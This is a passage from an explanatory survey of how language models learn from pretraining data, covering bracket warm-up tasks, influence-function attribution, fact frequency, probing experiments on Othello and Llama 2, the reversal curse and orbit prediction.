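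Training on false biology may have failed where training on stories about aligned AI worked because each false document contradicted different facts in a different way, while the roughly 7.5 million documents about aligned AI all repeated the same pattern.

### Brackets before words

Other experiments begin by training on text with no content. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained models on sequences generated by simple programs before training them on language, code or mathematics.

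Matching nested brackets is one such task. In a sequence like `( [ { } ] )`, each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. After `( [ { }`, the most recent bracket still open is `[`, so the next token can be `]` or a new opening bracket, but not `)`.

Suppose there are 64 kinds of bracket, and at each step a closing bracket is as likely as an opening one. A model that has learned the rule gives the correct closing bracket a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. A model that hasn't must spread that 1/2 over all 64 kinds, so each gets 1/128, for a loss of 7 bits. A model can avoid the extra 6 bits only by looking back and finding the right earlier token, because knowing which brackets are common doesn't help.

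Jiang and colleagues tested what very small models learn from warm-up tasks such as bracket training. In one test, the models read 30 pairs of symbols and then had to recall the partner of one symbol. Accuracy was about 10% without the bracket training and 98% with it. The best warm-up task depended on the skill. For each skill, the benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the tokens within the warm-up sequences, so the models must have learned something from the order of the symbols. Scrambling the trained weights within each layer also destroyed most of the benefit, so the warm-up did more than set the weights to a convenient size.

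The benefit carried over to real text. For these experiments, Jiang and colleagues used other tasks, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates from it. After the warm-up, models reached the same loss with 55% of the usual amount of web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. For web text, 2.1 million meaningless tokens replaced about 295 million real ones, or roughly 140 real tokens for each meaningless one. Before moving to real text, the researchers reset the numbers that represent individual tokens, so the models could not carry over anything they had learned about particular symbols.

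These were small models on short runs, and a head start might disappear with more training. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore tested models with up to 7 billion weights. Their main task was a variant in which different kinds of bracket may cross, as in ( [ ) ]. The models trained on about a billion tokens of this task, then on 21 billion tokens of ordinary text. Across four corpora, the average gain on ten benchmarks was 0.8 points for models with 500 million weights, 1.4 for 1 billion and 1.3 for 3 billion. A warm-up of the same length on ordinary text made almost no difference.

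The gains also lasted through longer runs. On Marin's data mixture, a model with 3 billion weights that was first trained on brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while one trained without them scored 62.0 after 84 billion, so about a billion tokens of brackets replaced at least 21 billion tokens of text. At 7 billion weights, the average gain fell to 0.6 points, though those runs were short for a model of that size.

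Earlier researchers had thought that brackets teach grammar because sentences also nest one clause inside another. Yamaguchi and colleagues found little support for this. When models had to choose between two sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, only one of 12 combinations of corpus and model size showed a stable improvement. On a test that repeats a list of nouns from earlier in the text, the loss fell in all 12, although for one combination it fell in only two of three repeated runs. A task without nesting, in which each state of a grid follows from the one before, helped about as much as brackets. All the useful tasks required the model to find a particular earlier position, so Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that this is the skill that carries over.

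Removing duplicates was among the best tasks for Jiang and colleagues, but it lowered benchmark scores by 7.2 points for Yamaguchi and colleagues, who argue that a model can solve it by keeping track of which tokens have appeared, without locating any of them. The amount of training also differed. Jiang and colleagues used a few million tokens in sequences of at most 128, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion in sequences of 4,096. Training on this task may help at first but, if continued for long, teach habits that later training has to undo. Jiang and colleagues saw a hint of this in their smallest models. Keeping all the weights from this warm-up gave slightly worse average results on four simple tasks than no warm-up, while keeping only the attention layers, which fetch information from earlier positions, gave much better results.

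Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that the gain from brackets almost vanished when the later corpus contained only code and mathematics, and they conclude that the method needs web text. But nearly all their benchmarks are in ordinary English, which a model trained on code would presumably handle badly with or without a warm-up. Jiang and colleagues measured the loss on code itself and found a benefit.

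Brackets contain no facts or vocabulary, so anything a model gains from them must be general skill. Part of ordinary pretraining evidently goes into learning to look things up in earlier text, and data that is much easier to produce can teach some of that. The reduction in training does not measure the full share of pretraining that goes into skills, because others, such as following an argument or judging what a speaker means, may be learnable only from real text. The 3-billion-parameter model still needed 63 billion tokens after the brackets, and the experiment cannot show how much of that training taught facts and how much taught skills.

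## Tracing answers back to training documents

A model may produce a correct answer from its training in several ways. It may reproduce a passage word for word, as when it recites a software licence. It may recall a fact that many documents state in different words, such as the height of Mount Everest. Or it may apply a procedure to new material, as when it works out (7 − 4) × 7 after training on other arithmetic. Removing a source before training shows how that source affects average scores, while training-data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to a particular answer.

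### Text copied word for word

Researchers look for copying by searching the training corpus for phrases from a model's answer. OLMoTrace, a tool for the Allen Institute's open models, does this with an index of the training text. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's answers to moral questions in several languages. Most of the matching text came from pretraining, but answers in languages other than English drew more on later training stages. This difference may show where the model picked up its wording rather than where it learned about morals, because the later stages contain more text that looks like a written-out explanation.

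In a stricter test, researchers give the model the opening of a training document and check whether it continues with the exact text. A model that picks tokens according to its probabilities is unlikely to reproduce a long passage unless it gives every correct token a probability close to 1. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, its chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 0.99 per token, the chance is about 61%.

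A model's size also limits how much of its training text it can copy. The smaller Olmo 3 has 7 billion weights, which take up 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. At an assumed loss of 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) per token, recording the exact wording of all 5.93 trillion tokens in its corpus would take about 17 trillion bits, even if the model's predictions were used to compress the text. If the weights stored nothing else, they could hold less than 1% of the corpus exactly. This is a rough ceiling for typical text, not a measurement of what the model has stored. A model can hold more passages that are repeated or easy to predict, because each takes fewer bits.

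### Facts and how often the corpus mentions them

Models answer questions better when the training corpus mentions the answer more often. According to *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026), Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models did poorly on questions when related information appeared only a few times in their training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested the same relationship with nanochat, a small open model trained on FineWeb-Edu, and used a language model to verify that each counted document contained the answer. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared in 51 or more documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five.

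Accuracy also tended to rise with the count when nanochat could read a relevant document while answering, which suggests that questions about common facts are easier for other reasons too. Counts are also less precise when nobody checks the documents. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact every time the two names in it appear in the same sentence. By that rule, "The train from Paris crosses half of France" would count as a statement that Paris is the capital of France.

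Fame is another confounder, because a count from one corpus partly measures how well known a fact is everywhere. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and tested it on 7,731 facts. To pass on a fact, the model had to rank the correct answer above up to 59 others in three differently worded sentences. It passed on 3.6% of all the facts, but on 18.8% of the 601 whose two names occurred together at least ten times in its corpus. The smallest GPT-2 model, trained on quite different text, also did much better on those 601 facts (28.1%, compared with 7.1% overall).

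To test whether the sentences themselves mattered, Sindlinger and colleagues removed them and trained the model again. They did the same with a second model, trained on English Wikipedia. For each well-supported fact the model had learned, they deleted every sentence containing both names. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names, unless that name had at least 30,000 mentions. Accuracy on the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

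More individual answers changed than these percentages show. The original model got about 660 of the facts right. The retrained model got 261 of those wrong, but got about 160 others right. Some of the gains came from weakening a wrong answer that competed with the right one. For example, a model could more easily choose Prague as the Czech capital once most mentions of Warsaw were gone. Some of the gains and losses may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model only once and gave the two models their text in different orders.

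The model still answered correctly about roughly 400 facts after the deletions. The filter could have missed unusual forms of a name, or facts spread over two sentences. A model can also guess a fact from related ones, such as a person's birthplace from their surname. Frequent mentions probably do help a model learn a fact, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from a sentence stating it.

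### Calculating a document's influence

Searching and counting require a researcher to decide beforehand what a relevant document looks like. Influence functions avoid this by estimating how an answer's probability would change if one document had counted for slightly more or less in training. Retraining the model without the document would measure a similar effect directly, but would take a new training run for every document.

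Instead, researchers estimate the effect from the finished model:

influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document)

∇L(document) is a list of slopes, one per weight, that give the direction and strength of the document's push on the model. H, the curvature matrix, describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus bends as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the push on weights that the rest of the corpus strongly constrains. ∇L(answer) shows how a small change in each weight affects the answer's loss. The raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

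The formula follows from the fact that all slopes of the average loss are zero at its minimum. Giving the document a small extra weight ε adds ε∇L(document) to them. The weights then shift by some amount Δ until the slopes are zero again:

HΔ + ε∇L(document) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(document)

Multiplying this shift by ∇L(answer) gives the change in the answer's loss, which is −ε times the influence. So a positive influence means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more probable.

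Suppose a model has two weights that don't interact. The document's slopes are 4 and 1, the answer's slopes are 1 and 2, and the curvatures are 8 and 0.5. Dividing the document's slopes by the curvatures gives 0.5 and 2, so the influence is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 = 4.5. Without this division, the result would be 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6, and two-thirds of it would come from the first weight, which can barely move without raising the loss on the corpus.

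For a model with 7 billion weights, the curvature matrix has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. A common approximation called EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the slopes at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces 256 trillion entries with 32 million. TrackStar instead compresses the lists of slopes and estimates the curvature from the compressed versions. The simplest method leaves out the curvature and measures how similar the slopes are.

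The formula behind all these methods assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training large models well before that. Researchers can adjust the calculation to work anyway, though the result is then no longer exactly the effect of removing a document.

### Facts and procedures in two Cohere models

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Scoring the whole corpus for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million 512-token passages, about 2.5 billion tokens in total. They gave each model 40 factual questions, half of which it answered correctly, and 40 questions that required mathematical reasoning. The reasoning questions covered two-step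 arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line for both. The models could solve at least 80% of problems of these types.

For each question, Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer in the 500 most influential passages, the top 0.01%. They found it for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as the year in which Yale's Beinecke Library opened. Some passages contained the answer in Spanish or Portuguese.

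Ruis and colleagues found only two answers to the reasoning questions in the top 500, both for the smaller model and both pieced together from steps in separate passages. They then searched a random part of the sample by keyword and found steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems in documents outside the top 500, so some relevant text was available but had little influence. The search found a complete answer to only one of the 20. They expect that it missed others, but without knowing how many, it is hard to say how much the absence of complete answers from the top 500 means.

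Demonstrations of the method ranked highly instead. To find the slope of the line through two points, one calculates

slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

Passages that explained this formula or implemented it in code appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, which is equally useful whatever numbers the question contains.

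If a model has learned a procedure, the same passages should help with every question that calls for it. Ruis and colleagues therefore took pairs of questions and compared how all 5 million passages scored for each. The scores correlated for many pairs of the same mathematical type, most strongly for slopes in the larger model, but not for most pairs of factual questions. They also mostly did not correlate for questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning. The researchers still attribute some of the correlation they found to how the steps were formatted.

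Single passages usually had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones, after Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the answer's total loss to allow for differences in length. This doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning draws on more documents, because in the larger model the highest-ranked passages held a bigger share of the total positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. The researchers suggest that a model may need to be trained on a fact many times to memorise it. They also warn that the difference may be noise, because the top passage for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

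The models could instead rely on rare documents for reasoning, and the sample of 2.5 billion tokens may be too small to include any of them. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for simple arithmetic, especially since the passages they found were relevant. The scores also covered only pretraining text, although the answers came from fine-tuned versions of the models.

The results also bear on the dispute over whether training on code helps with mathematics. Stack Exchange supplied about ten times its expected share of the most influential passages for reasoning, and other code sources supplied about twice theirs. But code was similarly common among the passages that made the answers less probable, which fits the mixed results from experiments that add code to the training data or remove it.

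### Checking the scores

A relevant passage at the top of a ranking is encouraging but doesn't prove the ranking is right. Ruis and colleagues checked their method on fine-tuning data, where retraining is feasible. Removing the examples it ranked as most influential lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. They did not repeat this check for pretraining, and such checks take a lot of compute even in small experiments. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours for its retraining.

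Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence scores against their filtered models. They used facts and grammatical rules that a model learned from the full corpus but not from the filtered one, because the deleted sentences were probably responsible for the difference. In most settings, the deleted sentences scored higher on average than other sentences. The highest-ranked sentences for a single question were a less reliable guide. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained that construction. For facts, 35% of the best method's top ten sentences contained both names in the fact with the openly licensed corpus, and 26% did with Wikipedia.

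A version of EK-FAC did slightly worse on the Wikipedia facts. Only 19% of its top sentences contained both names, while 66% contained just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", because the scores are scaled in a way that gives a name more weight in a very short text. But a sentence with only one of the names can still affect the model's answer, since training on text that contains "Paris" often makes a model more likely to answer "Paris", whatever the question. An influence score should include this effect, which a search for documents that state the fact would miss.

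Sindlinger and colleagues used models that were tiny by current standards. They cite earlier work in which influential documents had a more abstract connection to the answer in larger models, so their results may understate what the method finds in a model like Command R.

Scores can also reflect the format of an answer more than its subject. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice, and structured data, and compared the gradients from different sets of questions. Sets with different subjects but the same kind of format had a similarity of about 0.4 after correction for noise, where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction. The similarity was about zero when the questions were the same but the kind of format differed.

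This is a reason to doubt that correlations like those in Command R come only from a shared procedure. But the two experiments differ in important ways. Kim, Jung and colleagues compared fine-tuning examples without correcting for curvature, while Ruis and colleagues scored ordinary pretraining passages with the correction and included look-alike questions as controls. The JavaScript function also looks nothing like a worked answer in English. Format probably explains part of the correlation, but it can't easily explain why passages about slopes ranked so highly.

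### Social reasoning and science in Olmo 3

Averaging influence scores over many documents can reduce the noise in individual scores. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, did this for the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3. They sorted its pretraining text by 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 bins, such as questions and answers about social life. They took up to 10,000 documents from each bin, 5.68 million in all. They then used TrackStar to estimate each document's influence on four sets of multiple-choice questions, and averaged the scores within each bin.

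SocialIQA asks about people's feelings and intentions in everyday situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two sets come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology. SocialIQA's pattern of influence across the bins correlated only weakly with those of the other three sets (0.06 to 0.22), which correlated strongly with each other (0.76 to 0.86). Text about literature and social life helped on SocialIQA and hurt on the others, which drew mostly on technical documentation.

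The most influential bin for SocialIQA was customer support about literature, which scored 16 standard deviations above the average bin. It had a negative influence on the other three tests. Its documents contain a lot of dialogue and address the reader directly, which might explain their connection to questions about people.

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) reports that social-science knowledge looked much more like science than like social reasoning, so the split is not simply between social and scientific subjects. Gradients can reflect the form of a text, so one explanation is that exam questions resemble documentation in style, while SocialIQA's short stories resemble conversation. The map alone can't show whether the split comes from style or from a difference in the reasoning itself.

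Because the sample draws equally from each bin, an average score describes the influence of a typical document in a bin, not how much the whole bin contributed to training. In the full corpus, the largest bin is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a rare kind of document can have the highest average score and still account for little of the model's skill.

Matlin and colleagues then tested the map with unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents. For each topic, they made the model unlearn the documents that most influenced a test and compared the damage with that from unlearning random documents on the same topic. For each test, the project page gives the median difference over 72 comparisons.

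| Test | Extra accuracy lost with influential documents (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The result supports the scores for social reasoning. The experiment doesn't support the scores for science reasoning, because on ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage than unlearning the supposedly influential ones. Matlin and colleagues call the validation partial. According to the revised version of their paper, unlearning was also selective in two other open models, but the map depended on the model and corpus.

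Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for training without the documents, since it changes a model already trained on them. In a separate article on unlearning, Ai2 describes work by Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach on an earlier Olmo model. They found that facts that appeared more often in pretraining were harder to erase, and that the apparent success of unlearning depended on how they measured it. A small drop after unlearning may therefore mean that the chosen documents mattered little, or that the model retained what it had learned from them.

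### Influence and necessity

A document can have almost no influence on a model's answer even when it states the exact fact that the model recalls. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trained on n documents that state a fact gives the right answer a probability of n / (n + 10). With 1,000 documents, the probability is 0.9901. Removing one lowers it by about 0.00001, while removing all of them lowers it to zero. An influence score estimates the effect of removing one document, so it can miss the combined effect of similar documents.

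A highly influential document may not have been necessary, because other text might have taught the model the same thing. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that have influenced a model most so far also need not be the best ones to train it on next. A model that can already calculate slopes may gain little from another page that explains how, even if an earlier page like it was important.

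## Tests of whether models learn the structure behind the text

A model that completes "Lyon is a city in" with "France" may have learned statistics of word sequences, such as how often "France" appears in sentences with "Lyon". Or it may have learned the facts about the world that led people to write those sentences, such as where Lyon is, and use them to predict the next word. Tracing the model's answers to training documents can't show which it learned, because it would have learned either from the same documents.

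Researchers can test whether a model uses a city's position to make predictions. Suppose they find the numbers inside the model that seem to represent Lyon's position and change them, leaving the text as it is. If the model uses the position, its predictions about distances and neighbouring towns should all shift to fit the new one. There is no reason to expect such a consistent shift if the numbers are only a by-product of word statistics. Researchers can also use a few examples to teach the model a new task that depends on position, then check whether it generalises by position or by something more superficial.

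*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines "world model", a common term in this debate, as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. This is a modest definition, since a model can meet it without being able to simulate what happens next.

### A single unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever found an early hint of such learning two years before GPT-2. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), they trained a network with 4,096 internal units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. They then gave it film reviews and found one unit whose value was high for favourable reviews and low for unfavourable ones. A cut-off on that unit's value classified 92.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for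 a classifier using all 4,096 units.

The unit also affected what the network wrote. When Radford and colleagues held it at its positive extreme, the network generated favourable reviews. At the negative extreme it generated complaints, though some contained a cheerful sentence. A reviewer's mood helps predict the text because it affects word choice throughout a review. It remained unclear why the network stored this information in a single unit.

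In *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI described the result as a surprise and expected it to hold for large prediction networks generally. Researchers have since found many other properties inside language models, but they usually look for a combination of many units instead of a single one. The 2017 network was also specialized. It did poorly on image captions such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", and Radford and colleagues suggested training on a wider mix of text.

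### What a probe can and cannot show

To look for a variable spread over many units, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier or formula trained on a model's activations. Activations are the numbers that a network computes in its layers while it processes a text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are activations, and the researcher fits the w's and b to examples with known answers. Suppose a probe for latitude has two activations and the formula 10h₁ − 4h₂ + 30. If "Oslo" produces activations of 3.2 and 0.5, the estimate is 60 degrees, which is about right. The language model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on names that weren't used to fit it.

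A successful probe shows that the model's representations contain the information, but the probe may have learned much of the task itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check in which researchers also train the probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can get right only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tend to be more selective than complex ones, which can memorise more.

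Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Belinkov cites an experiment in which every training example had the same value for some property, so the property could not have helped the model with its task. A probe could still learn to read the property from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, makes the same point about "leftover" information that later layers never use. To find out whether a model uses a variable, researchers have to change the variable and see whether the model's output changes.

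### Othello

Board games suit this test because the hidden state is known exactly. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs trapped between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares played, with no rules, board or disc colours.

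The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a network on data that left out every game beginning with one particular move of the four possible opening moves. On games that began with that move, which it could not have seen in training, its error rate was only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

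They then trained a probe to read the state of each square. The best one, a small network of its own, was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network. (Even random weights preserve some information about the moves.)

In the key test, the researchers paused the network partway through its calculation and adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They left the list of moves unchanged, then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most likely moves, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

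Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to make the same edit. Linear probes for black and white had done badly, with about 75% accuracy. But the network turned out to record whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%. An edit was then a single addition:

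new activations = old activations + α × direction

The direction comes from the probe, for example the direction for "mine" at square E6, and α sets the size of the push.

| Experiment | Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Flip a disc, giving a position that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 2022 | Flip a disc, giving a position that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
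| 2023 | Flip a disc by addition | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| 2023 | Remove a disc by addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each wrong move counts as two errors because it also takes the place of a legal one, so an average of 0.12 means about six wrong moves per 100 boards. The second row is the strongest evidence that the network learned to represent the board. No sequence of legal moves leads to those positions, so the network could not have learned their legal next moves from any game.

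The board explains only part of what the network does, however. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then and most of those are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the board still changed the predicted moves in these endgames, which suggests that the network combines the board with simpler rules.

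Later experiments support the main result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. Chawla and colleagues went further and trained small networks on two versions of the game at once. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost trapped discs, so the same moves can produce different boards. When the opening moves fit both versions, the best prediction is a weighted mixture:

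p(move) = p(A) × (1/number of legal moves in A) + p(B) × (1/number of legal moves in B)

A version of the game adds nothing to a move's probability if the move is illegal in that version. If versions A and B are equally likely and allow 10 and 8 moves, a move that is legal in both has a probability of 0.11, and a move that is legal only in A has a probability of 0.05. All the networks came close to the best possible predictions. They mostly used one representation of the board for both versions, and a probe trained on one version could be used to edit the board representation in the other almost as well as that version's own probe.

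In another pair, the rules were identical but Chawla and colleagues scrambled the names of the squares. The network's two sets of board directions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. A single rotation of one set raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random sets treated the same way. The network had learned the same board twice under different names, which is hard to explain by statistics of the names alone.

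### Places and dates in Llama 2

The Othello networks trained only on Othello. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for similar variables in Llama 2, Meta's family of general models trained on 2 trillion tokens. They ran tens of thousands of names of places, people and works through the base models and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date.

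The table gives R² on names the probes had not seen. R² is the share of the variation in position or time that the probe accounts for, so 1 is perfect.

| Names | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.79 | 0.89 |
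| News headlines (publication date) | 0.56 | 0.75 |

More complex probes did hardly any better. But a probe could draw a good map even if the model recorded only which country each place is in. It would learn each country's position from its training examples and put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore fitted probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they calculated the share of places whose estimated positions were closer to its true location than its own estimate was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5 on this measure. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but not at the right spot.

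They called this weak evidence that the model has a real map, since it could instead have recorded membership of regions that don't follow national borders. They also found individual neurons that track place or time, and reported that basic interventions on some of these neurons support the view that the model uses them. No intervention on Llama 2 was as complete as the Othello edits, where changing one disc produced the correct new set of moves.

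The map also shows that the two readings can overlap. Writers mention Lyon with Grenoble more often than with Lagos, so word statistics contain geographic information, and a model could build a map from them. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses Gurnee and Tegmark's data and finds curved structures for time and space in the smallest Llama 2 model. This finding adds detail about how a model stores a date or a position, but it doesn't show whether 2026 models contain better maps.

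There is causal evidence that models trained on broad text represent a more modest variable, the sense of an ambiguous word. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile. They compared how each model represented "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and checked whether the differences matched people's judgements of how related the meanings were. The match improved with size, from an R² of 0.15 in the smallest model to 0.60 in one with 6.9 billion weights, close to the 0.64 for agreement between people. In two of the smaller models, disabling attention heads (components that fetch information from earlier tokens) that linked "lamb" to the word before it made the match worse, particularly in the smallest model.

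### Facts that work in only one direction

A model that stored a fact as a relation between two things should be able to recall it starting from either one. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models often can't in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on statements about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When they then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

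The training objective helps explain why a model that learns "A is B" can fail to produce A when given B. Learning from "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but the model never has to predict A after B in that sentence. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. That comparison is less controlled, because the web contains far more sentences that start from the celebrity.

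The failure concerns how models store facts, because the same models can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash also reversed statements well when they were in the prompt but badly when it had learned them through fine-tuning. Adding restatements and inferences to the fine-tuning data helped. A current assistant that searches the web or reasons at length may well name the celebrity, but that wouldn't show that its weights hold the fact in both directions.

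### One biography, several wordings

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in an earlier part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, used invented biographies to test what makes a model able to use a fact it has stored. Their corpus described 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. After pretraining a small model on all the biographies, they fine-tuned it on questions about half the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

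A model trained on one biography per person could recite the text but answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. A model trained on five biographies per person, with different wordings and sentence orders, answered about 97% correctly. Both models had seen the same facts, so the difference was in how they stored them.

Probes suggested that a model trained on only one biography of each person tied the person's employer to that particular passage, so a question containing only the name didn't retrieve it. In such a model, a probe usually could not read the employer from the activations until the text reached the words just before it. After training on varied biographies of each person, a probe could read the employer from the activations at the person's name.

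This was a toy corpus of text generated from templates. Well-known facts are easier to learn from broad text, because many writers state them in many ways. A fact that appears on a single web page, or on many copies of it, is closer to the case of a person with a single biography. Paraphrasing has become standard practice in this line of work. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, paraphrases the biographies from the start in a test of how many facts different networks can store. The finding also gives developers a reason to have models rephrase web pages, as SK Telecom did for A.X K1.

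### Errors that follow the probability of the text

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% right when it was an unlikely one. The decoding was equally hard in both cases, and a program that decodes the cipher would work equally well on both.

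A model can make this kind of error even if it has learned something about the cipher, because its prediction combines two sources of evidence:

odds of the right word = odds from the cipher × odds from ordinary text

As an invented example, suppose the cipher favours the right word over a wrong one by 9 to 1. If both words are equally common in that context, the right word gets a probability of 90%. If the wrong word is 30 times as common, the odds become 9 to 30 and the probability falls to 23%. So the errors are evidence that the model doesn't follow the rule exactly, but they are consistent with a model that has learned the rule imperfectly and also relies on how common each word is.

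How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 did better on a shift of 13 letters, which people use online to hide spoilers, than on rarer shifts that are no harder.

In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was likely text. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to apply the rule and check the result, which can shrink this difference without removing its cause. Models have improved greatly since then, so neither set of scores should be taken to represent the systems of 2026.

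### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Newton's law explains the shape and applies to many other problems:

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r². F is the force between two bodies, G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and r is the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

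Vafa and colleagues simulated planets moving around suns, turned the positions into sequences and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT models, to continue them. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples in which the correct output was the force on the planet. A network that had organised its predictions around Newton's variables should have needed few examples to learn this, but the forces it predicted were poor. When the researchers searched for a short formula that fitted those forces, they got a nonsensical law, which changed with the set of solar systems they used.

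Although Newton's law generated all the training data, the network clearly did not need to recover it to predict well. Continuing a smooth curve through the recent positions may have been enough. Vafa and colleagues also gave several general-purpose models from 2025, including o3, some force values without explaining what they were, and the models failed to work out the missing values. Their training text certainly included Newton's law, so they failed because they did not recognise that it applied.

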